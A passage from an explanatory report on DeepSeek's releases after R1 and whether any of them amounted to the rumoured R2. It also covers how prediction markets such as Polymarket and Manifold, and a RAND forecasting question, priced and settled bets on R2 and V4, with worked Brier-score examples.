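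By late 2026, DeepSeek's smaller models had overtaken these scores. DeepSeek (2026) put V4.1-Flash ahead of the larger V4-Pro and planned to send all V4-Pro requests to it, but kept V4-Pro available because customers wanted it. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* that V4.1-Flash had the highest scores in DeepSeek's comparison on some coding and security tests but trailed the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on GPQA Diamond. Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat that early outside tests suggested V4.1-Flash was good value for money but had no clear lead in intelligence. An October update raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam to 44.0%.

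### Which release comes closest to R2?

R1-0528 and R2 were different models, unless The Information's sources were badly out of date. A month after R1-0528 came out, those sources were still describing R2 as an unreleased model that Liang disliked. R1-0528 could be mistaken for R2 because it arrived in the month for which DeepSeek had reportedly planned R2, carried the R name and was a large improvement. Betting markets needed rules on whether a point release like this one would count as R2.

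The evidence also suggests that V3.1 was not R2. Trivium China's *DeepSeek releases micro update* (2025) stated that it was not, and DeepSeek reportedly said when it released V3.1 that R2 had no confirmed date, which implies that the company considered R2 a separate model.

No comparable objection rules out V3.2 as R2. DeepSeek had built R1 on an existing base model, so a successor needed only to be a clearly better reasoning model on whatever base the company had, and V3.2's thinking mode met that standard. It also brought the improvement in coding that Reuters had mentioned, scoring 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified. There is less evidence that it could reason in more languages, the other hope Reuters reported. Raschka notes that Speciale's training was even closer to R1's, but Speciale could not use tools and DeepSeek presented it as an experiment.

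People who expected a new generation would reject all of these, because every model DeepSeek put behind `deepseek-reasoner` in 2025 was V3 with further training. DeepSeek trained V3.1's base on another 840 billion tokens, less than 6% of the 14.8 trillion it had originally used for V3. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) calls V4 the company's first new architecture since V3. V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is also the first of these models to exceed the 1.2 trillion in the R2 rumours. But it came nearly a year after R2's planned May launch, and DeepSeek marketed it as a general model, so it is hard to count it as R2.

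The most likely explanation is that R2 began as a separate reasoning model and DeepSeek used what it learned from the project in V3.1 and V3.2. Nobody at the company has confirmed this. If it is right, V3.2 is the closest equivalent to R2, but no release was R2 under another name.

### Why none of them had R1's impact

After R1's release, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% in a day and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3%, according to The Washington Post's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. Nvidia's shares also fell, but recovered part of the loss the next day. They rose by about 4% when R1-0528 came out in May, though the company had also just published its quarterly results.

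V3.1 met with near indifference. When the blogger Zvi tried to poll readers about it in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment*, well over 90% of respondents only wanted to see the results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 60 points on its index, against 59 for R1. Zvi treated it as a small upgrade and kept waiting for V4 and R2. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Touts Model That Outdoes Flagship in Agentic AI Step* likewise described an update to an older model while the industry awaited the next flagship. Fortune (2025) was more enthusiastic and presented V3.1 as a rival to OpenAI's GPT-5. Chinese chipmakers' shares did rise, as one of Zvi's readers pointed out, after DeepSeek said it had adapted the model to the next generation of Chinese chips.

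V3.2 impressed specialists such as Raschka, who had seen people on social media dismiss DeepSeek as a one-hit wonder. V4 was a much bigger technical step, but the markets hardly reacted. Reuters reported in BusinessWorld that South Korean and Taiwanese shares reached new highs on the next trading day. Artificial Analysis ranked V4-Pro second among models with freely downloadable weights, behind Kimi K2.6. A US government evaluation published by NIST, the national standards agency, rated V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the leading American ones.

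Analysts told Reuters that R1 had shocked investors because American technology shares were expensive and few people had heard of DeepSeek. By 2026 investors expected cheap, capable Chinese models, and several of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors were making them. A model called R2 probably wouldn't have caused a second crash in technology shares either, so the lack of one is weak evidence that DeepSeek never built a worthy successor to R1.

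## How did forecasters and betting markets handle R2?

The betting site Polymarket ran two contracts on R2, one on a release by the end of April 2025 and another on a release by the end of June, with about $265,000 of trading between them. Traders who bet against a release won both times, but this does not show that they expected the delay early on. The final prices were close to zero, as they would be for any launch that had plainly not happened, and the easily available records don't go back to February, when Reuters reported the plan for a May release.

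### What a price on Polymarket means

A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. A "No" share pays the reverse. Someone who buys "Yes" at 30 cents risks 30 cents to win 70, which is a good bet only if the event's chance is above 30%. Traders who think a price is too low buy shares and push it up, so the price works as a rough probability.

Prices are calibrated if events priced at 62 cents happen about 62% of the time. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) tested this on 353 million trades from Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi, and found that calibration varies by subject. Political prices stay too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the result had a real chance of about 83%. Sports prices were nearly right in the last two days. None of the categories Le compared covers AI releases, so the results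 don't provide a similar correction for a price on R2.

A contract with a deadline also mixes two questions, whether something will happen and when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, traders priced a strike by the end of that month at 20 cents and one by the end of the year at 75 cents, so they thought a strike likely, but not so soon. Across hundreds of geopolitical contracts, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. A day before the news broke, traders favoured "Yes" for 56% of unscheduled events, but for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates they knew in advance. An AI launch without an announced date is more like the unscheduled events, though the study did not cover launches.

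High accuracy figures for these markets can also be misleading. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of Polymarket's settled yes/no markets ended in "No". Someone who knew nothing about DeepSeek and always bet "No" would have been right about both R2 contracts.

### The R2 contracts

The April contract had 614 traders and about $216,000 of trading, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's records. In the last trades, "Yes" cost 0.1 or 0.2 cents. The June contract had 427 traders and about $49,000 of trading. Over its last 25 trades, the price of "Yes" fell from between 5 and 8 cents to about 0.2 cents.

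The more popular contract, which had a 30 April deadline, was the worse test of the Reuters report. A launch in early May, as originally planned, would have missed that deadline, so buyers of "Yes" were betting that DeepSeek would launch ahead of plan. "Yes" also lost in the June contract, even though its deadline left almost eight weeks for the original plan to slip.

Struct lists only the last 25 trades of each contract, without exact dates, and earlier prices don't seem to appear in press coverage. The closing prices don't show whether traders in March wrongly believed the report, as a price of 70 cents for "Yes" on the June contract would suggest, or largely discounted it, as 20 cents would. The blockchain holds every trade, so somebody could reconstruct the prices from the days around 25 February, which would be the best available evidence of how seriously traders took the May plan.

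Polymarket does not seem to have opened another R2 contract after June, and a question about R2's release is also hard to find on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Manifold, where people bet with play money, did have a question on R2's release date. In spring 2025 it also had a question on the name of DeepSeek's next reasoning model, and traders gave R3 a 4% chance. That question did not cover the possibility that the R series would end.

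### Did R1-0528 or V3.1 count?

Polymarket's rules for settling bets on R2 required the next major release in the R series. The model had to be open to the public and either be named R2 or be "clearly positioned as a successor to DeepSeek-R1". Intermediate versions, such as "DeepSeek-R1.5", did not count.

DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May, too late for the April contract but a month before the June deadline. The model was public, belonged to the R series and was much better than R1, but DeepSeek kept the old name and called it a minor upgrade. A model named R1 with a date attached is even harder to count as a new generation than one named R1.5. Traders evidently agreed, since "Yes" ended near zero.

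V3.1 appeared in August, after both deadlines, so it could not affect either contract. If the deadlines had been later, traders would have had grounds to dispute whether it counted under the same rules. V3.1 replaced R1 in DeepSeek's API, so it could reasonably be called a "successor". But the rules also required a release in the R series, and V3.1 had a V name and a decimal number, so "No" would probably have won.

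Traders on Manifold disagreed over whether V3.1 counted as V4. The question *When will Deepseek V4 be released?* would resolve on the release of V3's successor under any name, "probably" the model behind `deepseek-chat`. When V3.1 arrived behind that name, one trader bet that it met the criteria as written. Another replied that the wording was there to catch a true V4 under an unexpected name, and that V3.1 had the same architecture and number of parameters as V3. He added that V3-0324 would also have counted on a literal reading. The second trader's reading makes better sense of the question, but the criteria didn't clearly exclude an update to V3.

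Manifold's *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?* was a looser question than Polymarket's. It asked whether DeepSeek would publish the weights, or parameters, of its best model, provided that the model was close to the state of the art. It resolved "Yes" on 13 June 2025, presumably because of R1-0528, which Polymarket treated as only a revision of an old model.

### Questions that outlived R2

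Another Manifold question asked how R2 would score on a measure from the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. One commenter put R1's score at 27 minutes and R1-0528's at 31 minutes. When R2 didn't appear, the question's creator changed what R2 meant. Another comment said that DeepSeek would probably skip R2 and release V4 with and without thinking, and asked traders whether V4's thinking version should count instead.

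The question on Manifold became *R2 / V4-Thinking METR 50% time horizon*. Under its current rules, V4-thinking counts as R2, as does V4 itself if it reasons natively, but a separate model called R2 would take priority. This keeps the original purpose of forecasting DeepSeek's next big step after R1, but the question is different from the one early traders answered. They were forecasting a model expected within months, and V4 arrived in April 2026, after a further year of progress across the industry. By then, traders gave about a 70% chance to a time horizon between four and ten hours.

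In May 2025, the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, asked forecasters how well DeepSeek's best model would score at the end of the year on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. When the question opened, R1 was DeepSeek's highest-scoring model, with 60 points. Any later model could count, whether or not it was called R2, so the question avoided the dispute over names.

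RAND's question had another weakness, which was that Artificial Analysis could revise its index and lower every score. One forecaster, who had heard that R2 was coming soon, imagined R2 scoring 88 in June, OpenAI answering with a model that scored 90, and Artificial Analysis then making its test harder, which would bring every score back to around 50. A revision in February 2025 had just lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 90 to 62. Another participant thought a second revision unlikely within the year, but said that RAND should void the question if one came. An administrator eventually voided it. RAND gives no reason, so a change to the index is only a plausible guess.

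### Scoring a forecast of R2

A forecaster who read the Reuters report in February could use three estimates to work out the probability that a model called R2 would be out by the end of June. As an illustration, the forecaster might give an 80% chance that the reported plan is real, a 50% chance that DeepSeek releases the model by the deadline if the plan is real, and a 70% chance that the product carries the expected name if both of those hold.

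0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

Each step sounds fairly likely, but together they give only 28%. The true figure should be slightly higher, because DeepSeek could have released R2 even if the reported plan was wrong. A forecaster who focuses mainly on whether the sources are telling the truth can easily estimate 60%.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

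| Forecast | Score if R2 ships | Score if nothing ships |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.518 | 0.078 |
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |

DeepSeek released no model named R2, so the 28% forecast has a Brier score of 0.078 and the 60% forecast 0.36. Lower is better, so the more cautious forecaster did better this time. The 60% forecaster may still have been well calibrated, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. The first forecast implied a 72% chance of non-release and the second a 40% chance, so the outcome favours the first by 1.8 to 1, which is weak evidence.

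A long record would be much stronger evidence. Someone who gives a 60% chance to each of 50 unrelated launches should expect about 30 to happen, give or take three or four. If only 14 happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too high. The launches have to be unrelated, though. The April and June contracts both failed because of the same delay, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

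### Betting on V4

V4 attracted much more money. The table combines the R2 contracts with the main ones on V4, using Struct's totals.

| Contract | Deadline | Trading volume | Traders | Final price favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next R model | 30 April 2025 | $216,000 | 614 | No |
| Next R model | 30 June 2025 | $49,000 | 427 | No |
| Next V model | 30 April 2025 | $167,000 | 216 | No |
| Next V model | 15 March 2026 | $991,000 | 1,648 | No |
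| Next V model | 21 March 2026 | $59,000 | 290 | No |
| Next V model | 31 March 2026 | $742,000 | 1,416 | No |
| Next V model | 15 April 2026 | $271,000 | 1,305 | No |
| Next V model | 15 May 2026 | $273,000 | 487 | Yes |

Some early prices for V4 survive, and they overstated the chance of an early release. Reports first gave the date as Lunar New Year in mid-February 2026, then the first week of March, before China's annual parliamentary meetings, and then 9 March. At the start of March, an account marked as a bot bought "Yes" at 80% in Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* (2026), citing three outlets as independent sources for a launch that week. Other comments on the page trace the early March date to the Financial Times, so the three may not have been independent.

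Comments posted on the Manifold question with 18 days of March left mention prices of 64% and 48%. Two days later the price was back at 78%. A trader who bet against the rise found no news to explain it, only two purchases of 200 units of play money each. The question had only 32 traders, so a couple of them could move the price by tens of points. The price later fell to 10%.

Bettors were also too optimistic. A price page titled *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?*, dated 1 April 2026, shows "Yes" at 61.5% on Polymarket. Its commentary still expects V4 in the summer of 2025, so only the price is useful. V4 came out nine days after the deadline, giving that forecast a Brier score of 0.38. The same 61.5% on a release by mid-May would have scored 0.15. Traders were right to expect V4 that spring, but they expected it slightly too early. Anyone who expected R2, however, would have been wrong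 even with a deadline as late as December 2026.

Naming was a problem again in Manifold's *March 2026 AI model releases* (2026), which first let a smaller "V4-Lite" count as V4 because nobody knew what DeepSeek would release. On 4 March its creator renamed that option V4-Lite and added another for the full model. At that point, traders put the chance of release at 94% for the smaller model and 59% for the full one. The only sign of V4-Lite in the next two weeks was a change to DeepSeek's website on 9 March, which the company had not confirmed as a new model.

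Polymarket's rules for its 15 and 31 March contracts were about as short as those for R2. Later contracts explicitly excluded models "not positioned as the new V flagship model", including "V4-Lite" and "V4-Preview". Polymarket may have added the exclusions to prevent arguments over V4-Lite. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April and called it a preview.

Polymarket settles such cases through UMA, a system in which someone proposes an outcome, others can dispute it, and holders of UMA's digital token vote if the dispute continues. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported three rounds of disputes over the contract for a release on 24 April. Opponents argued that the rules excluded previews by name. Supporters could point to the flagship clause, which allowed a preview if DeepSeek was presenting it as its new main model. Either side could cite press coverage. In *China's DeepSeek launches preview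 of new AI model*, Muller (2026) wrote both that DeepSeek had released V4 and that it had released a preview. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) referred to "preview versions of a new flagship" model, which fits the exception almost exactly.

Those who wanted to count the preview as a release seem to have won. "Yes" last traded at 99.9 cents in both the 15 May contract and a contract on the exact release date. DeepSeek did not release the official version of V4-Flash until 31 July, so "Yes" could win in May only if the preview counted. Counting it was the better reading, because anyone could use the model and DeepSeek presented it as the successor to V3.

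By August Polymarket had widened its definition further. *Next DeepSeek Pro released by...?* (2026) counts newly dated builds and decimal versions, as well as a single successor without a tier name such as "Pro" if it becomes the flagship. Under similar rules, R1-0528 would have counted as the next R model, and the June 2025 contract would have paid out on "Yes". The wider definition still apparently excluded V4.1-Flash, which came out in September and was meant to take over V4-Pro's work, because its tier name was "Flash" rather than "Pro".

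The price of that contract meant very little. Two days after the market opened, Orrery's *Next DeepSeek Pro released by October 31, 2026?* showed "Yes" at 49 cents, up 22 points in a day. Only $248 had been traded, and the best offers to buy and sell were 75 cents apart.

### Were forecasters better at predicting AI progress?

Forecasters did better in 2025 at predicting AI capabilities. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, made forecasts for the end of the year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which sets machine-learning research problems, they expected a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated the result on the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on Cybench, a test of computer security skills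 (62% forecast, 82% actual).

These questions were easier because forecasters could extend the trend in earlier scores, and any company's model could set the record. If DeepSeek was late, Google or OpenAI might still raise it. R2's release date, by contrast, depended on one secretive company, and R1 was the only earlier model in the series.

Having a trend to extrapolate did not always make forecasts accurate. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

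The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas. Like a release, these changes depended on a company's decision. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill, however. The fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April.
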